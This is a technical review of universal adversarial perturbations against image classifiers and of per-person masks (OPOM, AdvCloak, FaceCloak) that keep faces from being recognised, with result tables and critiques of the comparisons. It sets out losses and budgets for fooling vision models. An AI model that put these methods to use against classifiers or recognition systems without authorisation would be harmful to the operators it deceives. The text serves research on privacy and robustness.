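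They computed perturbations for eight target classes and tested them on ImageNet photographs. On average, VGG-16 assigned the target class to 75.0% of the photographs when the perturbation was computed from ImageNet images, 75.1% when it was computed from COCO and 73.4% when it was computed from Places365. The average dropped most on VGG-19, from 71.6% with ImageNet to 64.5% with Places365, mostly because of one target class.

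The choice of background images still matters in other ways. Perturbations computed on plain white images or random noise failed, with success rates of 0.1% and 0.0% on VGG-19 for the target "sea lion". The network classified the white-image perturbation as a sea lion when it was presented alone, but almost never when it was added to a photograph. The attacker therefore has to optimise the pattern against the kind of clutter that real photographs contain, because recognition in isolation is not enough.

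The number of images matters too, especially if they are unrelated to the network's task. The table gives the share of test images that VGG-16 assigned to the target class:

| Images used | From ImageNet | From Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |

Calling images "noise" is a fair description with 1,000 of them, but with ten their content makes nearly all the difference.

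These patterns are also specific to the network. The "sea lion" perturbation for VGG-19 produced that label on 44.5% of images in VGG-16, and the VGG-16 perturbation did so on 13.7% of images in VGG-19. No other pair of networks exceeded 1.7%. Later attacks have largely overcome this limit. Xu and colleagues report average targeted success rates of 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Their CLIP-based method needs neither the target network nor its training images.

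### Locality, translation and learnability

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared perturbations that had to work on many images with perturbations that had to work on only one. This was the main difference between the two kinds, since they computed both by projected gradient descent with the same budget and a chosen target class. Most of their tests used a ResNet-18 network trained on ten broad categories of ImageNet photographs, such as birds, trucks and fungi.

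When magnified, their universal perturbations show recognisable shapes, such as a faint bird's head. To see whether the network also responds to these shapes, the team cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation, scaled them to equal strength because some were much fainter than others, and tested each one alone. The patches that most resembled the target class had the highest success rates. The team judged the resemblance by eye, which makes this the least rigorous of their tests. The success rate fell when the team blanked out the remaining areas or replaced them with copies of the best patch, so those areas also contributed a little.

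The recognisable parts of a perturbation need not lie over the main object in the photograph. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), perturbations optimised directly as pixel patterns with the target "goose" had most of their goose-like detail near the borders.

For the translation test, Park and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 256 images, shifted it sideways or vertically with wraparound at the edges, and added it back to the same image. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10%, the chance rate for ten classes. Universal perturbations still worked on a substantial share of images after such shifts.

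As the team pointed out, this follows partly from universality. A universal perturbation should work on a photograph and on a shifted copy of it. If the network's output depends little on where things are in the picture, shifting the photograph left has the same effect as shifting the perturbation right. The test therefore confirms that universal perturbations behave as expected, but gives little independent support to the feature account.

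The learnability test, which gave a more surprising result, uses a design from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. For each training image, the experimenter picks a random target class, perturbs the image towards that class and replaces its true label with the target. For example, an image of a dog perturbed towards "bird" is labelled "bird". The experimenter then trains a new network on these images and tests it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Any accuracy above chance must come from the perturbations, since the visible content has no relation to the new labels.

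A network trained on image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on the unaltered photographs, and one trained on universal perturbations reached only 23.2%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.3% and 23.3%. Park and colleagues then varied the number of images on which each perturbation had to work:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
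| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Image-specific perturbations with half the budget still gave 76.6%, so splitting the budget between two images does not fully explain the drop from one image to two. Universal perturbations for the same target also look much alike, so a new network can probably learn one repeated pattern for "bird" and little else about birds. But the team found that using more distinct universal perturbations helped only marginally.

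This only appears to contradict the correlation results, in which universal perturbations contain features and image-specific ones do not, because the two teams use the word "feature" differently. In the correlation experiments, a feature is a pattern that produces a response by itself, whatever the image. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use the word in this sense in the title of a summary of their work, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*. In the learnability test, a feature is a cue that helps to identify real objects. A faint bird outline that works on every photograph is a strong feature in the first sense, but it is a poor cue for identifying real objects.

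Park and colleagues also tested transfer across models, using another ResNet-18 and a VGG network. They counted only images on which the attack had worked on the original network. For every target class, universal perturbations transferred less well than image-specific ones, even though they carry over better to other images.

### Perturbations for chosen classes

A universal perturbation disrupts a network so broadly that its operator may notice. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, looked for a single perturbation that causes errors only on classes the attacker chooses. Their loss has two parts:

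L = α · L_chosen + β · L_other.

For an image from a chosen class, the first part is the amount by which the score of the originally predicted class exceeds the highest score of any other class. It becomes zero as soon as the network's prediction changes, so images that are already misclassified have no further effect. For all other images, the second part is the cross-entropy between the network's output and its original prediction, a standard error measure that penalises any departure from that prediction. Half of the images at each step come from the chosen classes, because the other images are much more numerous and would otherwise dominate.

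The team first computed a perturbation using only images from five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and used it to attack a ResNet-56 network. Accuracy on those five classes fell from 65.2% to 2.0%, but accuracy on the other 95 also fell, from 70.4% to 16.8%. The two-part loss made the perturbation more selective but weaker on its intended targets, with accuracy at 16.4% on the chosen classes and 53.1% on the others.

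The outcome varies a lot between classes. On ImageNet, with a budget of 15, the best result was for three kinds of aircraft on ResNet-152. Accuracy on these fell from 86.0% to 7.3%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 78.3% to 62.2%. For a group of space objects on VGG-16, the perturbation was barely selective, lowering accuracy by 20.0 percentage points on the chosen classes and 18.5 on the rest.

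The shortcut is more informative about shared directions than the successful attacks are. A perturbation learned from five classes did nearly as much damage to the other 95, so most of the weakness it exploited was common to all classes rather than specific to each. Some directions affect certain classes more than others, but the attacker has to search for them explicitly.

Grouping similar classes helped only a little. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of five related classes, such as fish or trees. For these groups, ResNet-56 lost on average about 34 percentage points more accuracy on the chosen classes than on the others. For two arbitrary groups of five, the gaps were 32 and 25 points. Similarity also helped only a little in the learnability test. Park and colleagues computed perturbations from images of a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog. A network trained on these perturbations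 reached 27.1%, compared with 23.2% for fully universal perturbations and 74.5% for image-specific ones.

Nobody seems to have published a rate in 2025 or 2026 for how often a perturbation computed for one image works on another image of the same class. The closest recent figure is the 3.3% that Lu and colleagues measured when they applied image-specific perturbations to new photographs, but they did not match the photographs by class.

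If the network largely ignores position, shifting a perturbation by more than eight pixels, as in the translation test, is equivalent to shifting the photograph instead. The targeted perturbations in that test would therefore fail even on a slightly shifted copy of their own photograph, which resembles the original far more than another picture of the same class would. Untargeted perturbations may do better, since any wrong label counts as success. Park and colleagues also computed perturbations from many altered copies of a single image. They describe these as "transferable", though less so than perturbations from different images. They give no rate and don't specify whether they mean transfer to new images or to new models.

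### The feature and geometric accounts compared

In the geometric account, universal perturbations arise from directions in which the decision boundary curves around many images. Jetley, Lord and Torr connected these directions to features in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), which preceded the correlation experiments. For each class, they found the directions in pixel space in which the boundary between that class and the rest curves most, then moved test images along them.

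In a network trained on CIFAR-10, one such direction was a faint diamond pattern. Adding or subtracting enough of it made the network classify almost any image as a frog. The curve of the frog score against the distance moved along this direction had nearly the same shape for every image, only shifted up or down. So the score was roughly a sum of two parts, one depending on the amount of the pattern and the other on the rest of the image.

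Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of the images along a limited set of directions. In many cases, a relatively small number of the most curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest ones were of little use. The network therefore relies on the curved directions to recognise ordinary images. Attacks concentrate on the same directions, so a network that did not use them would be harder to fool but also less accurate.

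The feature and geometric accounts both predict that a universal perturbation acts in much the same way on most images and pushes many of them towards the same label. Both can explain why the perturbation fails on some images. On the feature account, the pineapple's own features are too strong, while on the geometric account, the pineapple would be further from its boundary in the direction of the perturbation. Nobody has reported measuring both feature strength and this distance on the same images.

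They differ more clearly on what happens to the original image. If scores are sums, as in the frog experiment, the image's contribution stays intact and the perturbation outweighs it. But the lorikeet's highest score fell from above 20 to about 5, which would not happen if the perturbation's own modest scores were simply added to the image's. The two experiments used different networks and different kinds of perturbation, so the results may not actually conflict.

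Researchers also disagree about how many different universal perturbations there are. The 2017 team found nearly perpendicular ones for the same network and took this as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues doubt that angles between pixel vectors are the right measure, because their repeated attempts for one target produced similar shapes in different arrangements. A finely detailed pattern can be almost perpendicular to a copy of itself shifted by a few pixels, even if the network responds to both the same way.

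Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that does support the feature account. The 2017 algorithm, which pushes images across boundaries, fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of test images when it used ImageNet photographs, but on only 28.2% when it used unrelated images. Their own algorithm reached 76.8% with COCO images. They concluded that an effective attack does not need to exploit the curvature of the boundary.

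That conclusion is too strong. The two algorithms also differ in their loss and in how they update the perturbation, and either difference could explain the gap. An algorithm that never computes curvature may also still produce a perturbation that lies along a curved direction, as the 2017 algorithm did.

A cleaner test would measure the curvature of the boundary along perturbations made by the feature-based method. The curvature account would be in serious doubt if strong universal perturbations lay in flat directions, and the feature account would be if strongly curved shared directions produced no response when the network was given only the pattern. None of these experiments makes that comparison, and Zhang and colleagues' survey described research into why universal perturbations exist as "still in its infancy". The two accounts probably describe the same directions, since curvature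 and class features coincided closely in the networks that Jetley and colleagues studied.

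## One mask for all photographs of a person

A mask for all photographs of one person covers more images than a perturbation made for a single image, but fewer than a universal one. Zhong and Deng call their version OPOM, short for "one person one mask". A user computes the mask once, from at most ten photographs, and adds it to every later picture before posting it, so that face recognition systems fail to identify the user. This is a dodging attack by the person in the picture. Reusing the mask takes less time than computing a new perturbation for each picture, and if a server does the computing, the user has to send it photographs only once.

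CD-UAP, the attack on chosen classes, can't be applied directly to face recognition models because it relies on a classifier's scores for those classes. Face recognition models only produce embeddings, so the attacker has to decide which embeddings represent the person.

### Four ways to represent a person

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the photographs, f(X) the embedding of a photograph and H a set of embeddings that stands for the person. OPOM looks for the mask Δ that solves

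maximise Σᵢ D(f(Xᵢ + Δ), H), subject to |Δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j,

where D is the distance from an altered embedding to the nearest point of H. The same Δ appears in every term, so it has to push all the altered photographs away from H at once.

The simplest choice for H is a single point, the original embedding of the photograph in question. Each altered photograph then moves away from its own original, but nothing stops it from ending up close to another photograph of the same person. The other three choices use all the photographs. Each consists of weighted averages of the n embeddings, with weights that sum to 1, and they differ in the weights they allow:

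- The mean gives every photograph the weight 1/n, so H is one point shared by all of them.
- The affine hull allows any weights, including negative ones. For two photographs, it is the whole infinite line through their embeddings.
- The convex hull allows only weights between 0 and 1. For two photographs, it is the line segment between their embeddings.

Suppose that a person's two photographs have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), ignoring for now that real systems scale embeddings to length 1. The mask moves the first photograph to (2, −1). This point equals 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1), and the weights 2 and −1 sum to 1, so it lies on the affine hull and its distance from H is 0. The nearest point of the convex hull is (1, 0), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. The mask has moved the photograph well away from both originals, but the distance from the affine hull doesn't reflect this. The affine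 hull is too loose because it counts embeddings as this person's even when they are far from all of the photographs.

Scaling the embeddings to length 1 doesn't remove the problem with three or more photographs. If three embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also has length 1 and lies on their affine hull, but it is 0.41 away from their convex hull. With ten photographs, the affine hull can extend without limit in nine directions, and moving an embedding along any of them doesn't change its distance from the hull.

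The mean has the opposite problem, because it treats every photograph alike. The nearest point in the convex hull, by contrast, depends on the altered photograph. A face in profile, for example, might be closest to a mixture of mostly other profile pictures. Pushing the altered photograph away from the hull also guarantees a minimum distance from every original, because the hull contains them all.

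The optimisation is a variant of projected gradient descent with 16 steps. Each step begins by finding the nearest point of H for every altered photograph. A formula gives this point directly if H is an affine hull, but a convex hull requires a numerical solver.

### Protection on two benchmarks

Zhong and Deng built two benchmarks of 500 people each. Privacy-Commons uses photographs of ordinary people, with up to ten per person for computing the mask and five others for testing it. In each test, the probe is a masked photograph, and the gallery contains one unaltered photograph of the same person and 10,000 photographs of other people. Each of a person's five test photographs is used in the gallery in turn, with each of the other four as a probe, which gives 10,000 tests in all. Privacy-Celebrities has ten test photographs per person and 13,233 gallery photographs of other celebrities, which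 gives 45,000 tests.

The team computed the masks on three surrogates, all versions of ResNet-50 trained with different loss functions, and tested them on six other models. Three of these differ from the surrogates mainly in loss function (ArcFace, CosFace and SFace) and three in network design (MobileNet, SENet and Inception-ResNet). The perturbation budget was 8. The protection success rate is the share of probes whose nearest gallery photograph shows someone else. A stricter version is the share for which none of the five nearest photographs shows the person. Without a mask, both rates should be close to zero, because the models normally identify the test photographs.

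The table gives both rates, in percent, for masks computed on the surrogate trained with Softmax, the standard classification loss, and tested on ArcFace. "All cross-pairs" is another baseline, which pushes every altered photograph away from each original separately.

| Mask | Commons, nearest | Commons, nearest five | Celebrities, nearest | Celebrities, nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask for everyone | 53.4 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 37.9 |
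| Single point | 72.3 | 62.4 | 56.5 | 45.5 |
| Affine hull | 73.0 | 63.1 | 58.8 | 47.9 |
| Mean | 76.9 | 67.8 | 62.3 | 51.5 |
| All cross-pairs | 76.9 | 67.8 | 62.4 | 51.6 |
| Convex hull | 78.0 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 53.5 |

The mask for everyone and the single-point mask use the same loss and differ only in whose photographs they are computed from, so the 18.9-percentage-point gain on Privacy-Commons comes from fitting the mask to one person. Comparing across that person's photographs adds another 4.6 points, and the convex hull adds only 1.1 more. Most of OPOM's gain over the single-point mask therefore comes from using the photographs together rather than from the precise shape of the set.

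The mean and the cross-pairs do equally well because their objectives are closely related. The sum of an embedding's squared distances to all n originals equals n times its squared distance to their mean, plus a constant, so maximising one maximises the other. Zhong and Deng's objective doesn't square the distances, but the two masks still differ by at most 0.3 points for every combination of surrogate, target and benchmark.

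The advantage of the convex hull shrinks further when the attack includes methods for transferring across models. Zhong and Deng added momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, and DFANet, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate so that each step attacks a slightly different model. On Privacy-Commons, these additions raised the single-point mask from 72.3% to 80.2% and the convex hull from 78.0% to 81.2%, a gap of one point. The convex hull probably gained less because pushing a photograph away from many originals already varies the gradients, much as a changing surrogate does. On Privacy-Celebrities, the convex hull still led by three points.

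These rates measure transfer to new photographs and new models together. Zhong and Deng tested each kind of transfer separately, and a better description of the person improved both.

Protection varies a lot with the target model. Across the three surrogates, the convex hull mask protected between 56.8% and 86.6% of probes on Privacy-Commons and between 40.2% and 69.9% on Privacy-Celebrities. Inception-ResNet was always the hardest model to fool. A mask made for everyone sometimes protects better than a personal one. On Privacy-Celebrities, masks computed on the ArcFace surrogate protected 57.5% of probes from MobileNet when fitted to one person and 58.8% when fitted to everyone. With the CosFace surrogate, the figures were 53.0% and 55.7%. Perhaps a mask computed from ten photographs fits the surrogate too closely in these cases, while one computed from thousands is more general.

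### Changes in pose, lighting and appearance

In the failures that Zhong and Deng selected for inspection, the test photograph usually differed clearly from those used to compute the mask. The head was turned much further, the lighting was different, or something covered part of the face. They give no failure rates for these conditions, so it isn't clear how much each one matters. The pattern is consistent with the objective, which contains only the embeddings of the available photographs. If none of these shows the person in profile, neither the mean nor the convex hull is likely to represent their profile well.

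In the most demanding test of this kind, Zhong and Deng computed masks from web photographs of Benedict Cumberbatch and Martin Freeman, the lead actors in the television series *Sherlock*. They added the masks to frames from the series, in which the actors' hair, make-up and lighting differ from those in the photographs. They then measured the cosine similarity between each masked face and the average embedding of ten other web photographs of the same actor. The average similarity over the six models fell as they used more photographs to compute the mask, and they judged protection good with 15.

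That is more than the ten photographs used in the main benchmarks. The test also covers only two people and reports similarities instead of identification rates, so it shows that a mask can still work after a person's appearance changes, but not how often. Later work, such as *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), computes a mask from one photograph.

Zhong and Deng also tested their masks on commercial services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Face++, using five photographs of each of 50 people. Masks computed on a single surrogate did not work well enough. Masks computed on surrogates trained on three different face collections significantly reduced the average similarity between photographs of the same person.

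### Strength against computing time

A perturbation computed for one photograph only has to work on that photograph, so it should protect better than a shared mask. But each new photograph needs its own computation. In Zhong and Deng's tests, three methods of this kind took 1.65 to 3.50 seconds per photograph with a graphics processor and 6.69 to 41.20 seconds without one. Once a person has a mask, adding it to a new photograph takes practically no time.

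In *AdvCloak*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared all three kinds of mask on Privacy-Commons. They scaled every mask to the same overall length, which made OPOM's rates slightly lower than in the original tests. The rates below are averages over the six target models, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

| Method | Mask works on | Time per person | Time per new photograph | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
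| GAP | everyone | none | none | 27.6% |
| OPOM, convex hull | one person | 2.81 s | none | 71.2% |
| AdvCloak, convex hull | one person | 0.05 s | none | 79.8% |
| FIM | one photograph | none | 1.65 s | 89.2% |
| LowKey | one photograph | none | 2.35 s | 89.6% |
| AdvFaces | one photograph | none | 0.01 s | 88.1% |

The low figure for GAP understates how well masks for everyone can work. In Zhong and Deng's own tests with this surrogate, which used the full budget of 8 without rescaling, their mask for everyone averaged about 46% and the convex hull mask 76.5%, so the convex hull mask still did better, but by a smaller margin.

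OPOM saves much less time compared with AdvFaces than with FIM. FIM and LowKey optimise a perturbation for each photograph, whereas AdvFaces uses a neural network trained in advance to produce one in a single pass. For a one-minute video at 25 frames per second (1,500 frames), FIM would need about 41 minutes and AdvFaces about 15 seconds, while OPOM would need 2.81 seconds for a mask that covers the whole video. The time saved over AdvFaces is a weak reason to give up 17 percentage points of protection, but a fixed mask is still simpler to apply and doesn't require running a network on every picture.

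AdvCloak applies the same idea to personal masks. Liu and colleagues first trained a generator to produce a perturbation for any single face, then trained it further on 3,000 people with 16 photographs each. There, the generator produces a perturbation for each of a person's photographs, and the average of these perturbations has to work on all the photographs. A second network, trained to tell altered photographs from originals, pushes the generator towards masks that look natural. To make a mask, a new user runs the generator on about ten photographs and averages the results, which they can do on their own device.

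The second stage of training improves protection. When Liu and colleagues averaged the perturbations that AdvFaces produced for ten photographs of a person, the resulting mask protected 73.4% of new photographs, compared with 78.4% for the basic version of AdvCloak. Much of AdvCloak's advantage over OPOM comes from better transfer to other kinds of network. OPOM's convex hull mask was slightly better on the ArcFace target, at 83.0% against 81.1%, but on MobileNet it reached only 64.4%, against 83.7% for AdvCloak.

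### Masked photographs in the gallery

All these tests assume that the stored photographs are unaltered. That is realistic for someone whose pictures are already online, but it may not remain so. A company that collects photographs from social media will also collect the masked ones, often with a name attached. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of tools against face recognition, that operators sometimes add a new photograph to the stored ones after identifying the person in it, as US border authorities do with photographs of foreign travellers.

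A shared mask can then help identify its user. Suppose two photographs of a person have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.96, −0.28), and the mask adds (−1, 1) to each, giving (0, 1) and (−0.04, 0.72). The cosine between each masked photograph and the other one's original is below zero, so neither matches an unmasked gallery. But the mask has moved both embeddings to nearly the same place, and the cosine between them is above 0.99, so the masked photographs match each other.

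Real masks don't shift every embedding by exactly the same amount, but protection still drops sharply when the gallery photograph carries the same mask as the probe. With the Softmax surrogate and ArcFace as the target, Zhong and Deng's protection rate fell from 78.0% to 20.1%. Across all surrogates and targets, the rate with both photographs masked was between 9.3% and 24.5%.

An extension of the method gives each person several masks. Its objective still pushes every masked photograph away from the person's original embeddings, but it also pushes copies of a photograph with different masks away from each other. The table gives the average protection with the same surrogate and target. When a person has more than one mask, the gallery photograph and the probe carry different masks.

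| Masks per person | Unmasked gallery photograph | Masked gallery photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 54.7% | 81.4% |

Using five masks solves the problem of the masked gallery but lowers protection against an unmasked one by 12 points, and using ten lowers it by 23 points. Each mask gets weaker as their number grows, because they have to share the available budget and directions. Once the gallery contains a photograph with each of the five masks, any further picture matches one of them. Zhong and Deng did not test a gallery with both masked and unmasked photographs of the same person, which a company would probably have after a few years. A probe would need to escape both kinds. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

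A consistent change to every photograph can make a person easier to find. *Protego* (2025) describes a tool for cases where both the stored photographs and the probe are protected. The tool uses a loss that makes a person's protected photographs differ from each other. With this loss, searches retrieved 18.09% of the person's stored photographs, a measure called recall. Without it, recall was 78.52%, higher than the 71.68% for unprotected photographs.

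### Recognition systems that adapt

Masks face a further problem if the operator can change the recognition model after the photographs are public. The main evidence comes from tools that alter gallery photographs instead of probes. *Fawkes*, released in 2020, alters the photographs a user posts so that the gallery holds misleading embeddings and a later unaltered photograph, for example from a security camera, fails to match. Its developers reported at least 95% protection however the operator trains the model, and robustness against a variety of countermeasures. LowKey, which Liu and colleagues used above to alter probes, was also designed for gallery photographs.

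In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that no such tool can give lasting protection, because the user can't change an altered photograph's perturbation once someone has copied it, whereas the operator can keep trying new models on it. The team tested such tools on photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 of these people in turn, they altered all the person's stored photographs and then tried to identify the person from unaltered ones. An ordinary model failed in 55% to 77% of cases, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for people without protection.

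They then acted as an operator who knows which tool people are using. They ran the tool on public photographs of half of the celebrities and trained the model further to give the original and altered versions the same identity. The retrained model's error rate was no higher for people who used the tool than for the average person. The operator only needs to run the tool, which is easy when it is public. A separate detector could also recognise altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so an operator could discard them if it had unaltered ones to use instead.

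An operator who knows nothing about the tool can defeat it by waiting for a newer face recognition model. An updated version of Fawkes made the model it targeted misidentify every test photograph, but it failed against MagFace, a model published in March 2021. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. Updating the tool doesn't protect older pictures. When half of a user's photographs carried the original Fawkes perturbation and half the updated one, the error rate of the model that the update targeted was only 6%. A single unprotected photograph in the gallery also greatly weakened the protection.

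This also applies to OPOM's main use, protecting photographs posted online, even though OPOM protects the probe and assumes an unmasked gallery from the start. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude attacks on probes from their argument. They say the person evading recognition has the advantage there, because the operator has to commit to a model first and the user can then adapt to it. That is true of a picture altered just before a system checks it, but a photograph posted online stays fixed. Someone can save the masked photograph and compare it with the same unmasked gallery years later, using a newer model. As Wenger and colleagues put it, operators can try "as many times as they want" to break the protection.

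Another experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues supports this concern. They computed image-specific perturbations on four ImageNet classifiers from 2015 or earlier and added them to test photographs, much as OPOM adds its mask to a probe. The attack transferred well to models of the same period but was nearly useless against later ones. OPOM's six target models differ in design and loss function, but they are too close in age to test this. None of these studies trained a model on OPOM masks. Each person has a different mask, so a model trained to resist other people's masks might still be vulnerable to a new one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues regard designing a tool that varies enough between users for this to work as an open problem. Future models could still defeat such a tool.

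Anyone who has the same photograph with and without a fixed mask can also subtract one version from the other to recover the mask, apart from small compression errors, and then remove it from all the person's other pictures. Using a separate perturbation for each photograph avoids this weakness. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (2024) makes use of this reversibility by providing a key with its personal mask, which lets recognition systems the user trusts restore the original photographs. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a personal mask trained against a model that tries to undo it, which makes the mask harder to remove without the key.

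The Fawkes team doesn't seem to have published a direct rebuttal. When the tool came out, its co-author Ben Zhao told the University of Chicago's computer science department that he expected "short term countermeasures" but thought such tools would remain important in the long run. The later survey by Wenger and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on Fawkes, is more cautious. They conclude that no existing tool gives strong protection against systems that keep evolving, and that operators who keep adapting may eventually defeat tools that alter the gallery. In their view, tools that alter the probe have the advantage that unprotected photographs already online don't weaken them, but the protection is "only one-time".

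The two teams draw different conclusions from this. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues want laws that restrict face recognition, because they see no technical solution. Wenger and colleagues think better tools are still possible, and suggest that online platforms could apply them instead of individual users. A platform could also protect pictures of a person that their friends post, which a personal mask applied on the user's own device can't do.

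## One photograph and a face generator

OPOM computes a person's mask from up to ten photographs, and some methods use far more. *Protego* learned each mask from 60% of a celebrity's pictures, or 67 to 81 pictures for each of the four people it lists as examples. Many users don't have that many good photographs, or don't want to send them to a server. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, by Zachary Yahn, Fatih Ilhan and colleagues, proposes FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph. It uses a generative model to supply the variation that more photographs would have provided.

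### Eight generated pictures and two anchors

FaceCloak computes the photograph's embedding with ArcFace. Arc2Face, a generator that turns such embeddings back into faces, then produces eight pictures of the same person with different expressions, lighting, head positions, clothing and backgrounds. FaceCloak optimises a single mask δ over all eight pictures.

OPOM pushes a person's altered photographs away from that person's own embeddings. FaceCloak uses the faces of two other people instead, chosen from a gallery. The near anchor G⁺ is the face whose embedding is closest to that of the user's photograph, and the far anchor G⁻ is the one whose embedding is furthest from it. For the generated pictures S₁, …, S₈ and the surrogate model f, FaceCloak minimises the average of

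‖f(Sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁻)‖ − ‖f(Sᵢ + δ) − f(G⁺)‖.

This pulls the altered pictures towards the distant stranger and pushes them away from the lookalike, who stands in for the user.

Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for the user, (0.8, 0.6) for the near anchor (a lookalike) and (−1, 0) for the far anchor (a stranger). Moving a picture's embedding to (0, 1) or (0, −1) takes it equally far from the user's. But the loss is 0.52 at (0, 1) and −0.37 at (0, −1), so the optimisation favours (0, −1), which is farther from the near anchor. The loss can never fall below minus the distance between the two anchors, and embeddings of length 1 reach that minimum only at the far anchor, so FaceCloak dodges recognition by trying to impersonate a stranger.

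Pulling every photograph towards the same point may also make the masked photographs match each other, as happens with OPOM, but Yahn and colleagues tested only galleries of unmasked photographs.

### Three ways to concentrate the perturbation

The basic perturbation budget is 8, as in OPOM. FaceCloak adds three techniques that strengthen the mask where the change should be most effective or hardest to see.

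Region-Stickers are boxes drawn around the eyes, nose and mouth after a landmark detector locates these features in the user's photograph. Inside the boxes, each pixel value may change by up to 32 instead of 8. The High-Pass Mask gives the same larger budget to areas of fine detail, where noise is harder to see than on a smooth cheek. To find these areas, FaceCloak subtracts a blurred copy of the picture from the original and selects the pixels where the difference exceeds a threshold. Learnable Attention gives every pixel a random initial weight and adjusts the weights by gradient during optimisation. FaceCloak multiplies the perturbation by these weights before clipping it to the budget, so Learnable Attention redistributes the perturbation without raising the limit.

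### Checking the comparison with OPOM

On Privacy-Commons, FaceCloak's average protection rate over six target models was 85.4% with ArcFace as the surrogate, 86.7% with CosFace and 88.3% with Softmax. On Privacy-Celebrities, all three rates were between 80.9% and 81.1%. Yahn and colleagues conclude that FaceCloak outperforms 11 other methods that give each person one mask, except in two comparisons with MobileNet as the target. They took the other methods' rates from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods.

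The copied rates make OPOM look weaker than it was in its original tests. The Privacy-Commons rates listed under the ArcFace surrogate are those Zhong and Deng reported for Softmax. OPOM's rates under the other two surrogates, and all its rates on Privacy-Celebrities, come from the retest by Liu and colleagues with rescaled masks, in which OPOM did worse.

The results for the sixth target model are also doubtful. It was the hardest model for OPOM to fool, with protection of 56.8% to 63.2% on Privacy-Commons, but the easiest for FaceCloak, with 96.9% to 97.9%. The two papers may well have tested different networks, since Zhong and Deng call theirs Inception-ResNet, while Yahn and colleagues describe theirs as Inception Resnet-50 and label it IR50.

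The table therefore leaves out the sixth model. It gives average protection on Privacy-Commons over the other five, using OPOM's convex hull version.

| Surrogate | FaceCloak | OPOM, as listed for comparison | OPOM, original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 83.2% | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| CosFace | 84.5% | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| Softmax | 86.3% | 70.1% | 77.3% |

FaceCloak still leads, but by 4.0 to 9.1 percentage points instead of 5.9 to 16.2. It also loses two more individual comparisons. Against SFace, OPOM's original rates were 82.7% with the ArcFace surrogate and 83.0% with CosFace, compared with 80.5% and 81.3% for FaceCloak.

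The larger budget for selected pixels probably explains much of the remaining lead. If those pixels made up a fifth of the picture, a mask that used its full budget everywhere would be twice as long as one limited to 8 throughout, because √(0.8 × 8² + 0.2 × 32²) = 16. Yahn and colleagues don't report the actual share of selected pixels.

The test conditions differ too. Zhong and Deng put one photograph of the person in the gallery at a time, whereas Yahn and colleagues put in all the person's other photographs, which makes dodging harder. But FaceCloak takes its anchors from a gallery, apparently the same one used in the test. OPOM works without this information, and a real user wouldn't know what the operator has stored.

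Running OPOM under the same conditions would settle most of these questions. Other researchers could do this because the code page, git-disl's *FaceCloak*, links to the photographs and models used in the tests.

### What the generated pictures contribute

To measure each device's effect, Yahn and colleagues started from a plain version of FaceCloak with the generated pictures and the anchors but none of the three devices. The table gives average protection rates over the six target models.

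| Version | Privacy-Commons | Privacy-Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| With Region-Stickers | 85.8% | 86.7% |
| With Region-Stickers and Learnable Attention | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| With all three devices | 86.8% | 87.5% |

Region-Stickers account for 9.2 of the 10.2 points gained on Privacy-Commons. It isn't clear whether they help because they cover the eyes, nose and mouth or because they allow a stronger perturbation. Testing boxes of the same size in random places would separate these explanations, but Yahn and colleagues did not do this. In another experiment, raising the budget of the entire mask from the lowest setting to the highest increased average protection from 67.0% to 85.6%, so strength alone can have a similar effect.

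Without the devices, one photograph and a generator do about as well as OPOM with up to ten real photographs. On Privacy-Commons, this plain version averages 76.6% over all surrogates and targets, while OPOM's original rates average 74.8%. That small lead may depend on the doubtful sixth model. A separate run with eight generated pictures, apparently also without the devices, averaged 75.0% over all six models but 71.8% over the first five, where OPOM's original averages were between 77.1% and 79.2%.

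The Privacy-Celebrities results look much better for the generated pictures. Yahn and colleagues compare FaceCloak with other methods on this benchmark using rates that average 81.0%, which matches the figure for the plain version rather than the full version's 87.5%. If the comparison does use the plain version, FaceCloak beat OPOM's original average of 58.9% by 22 points without any extra budget.

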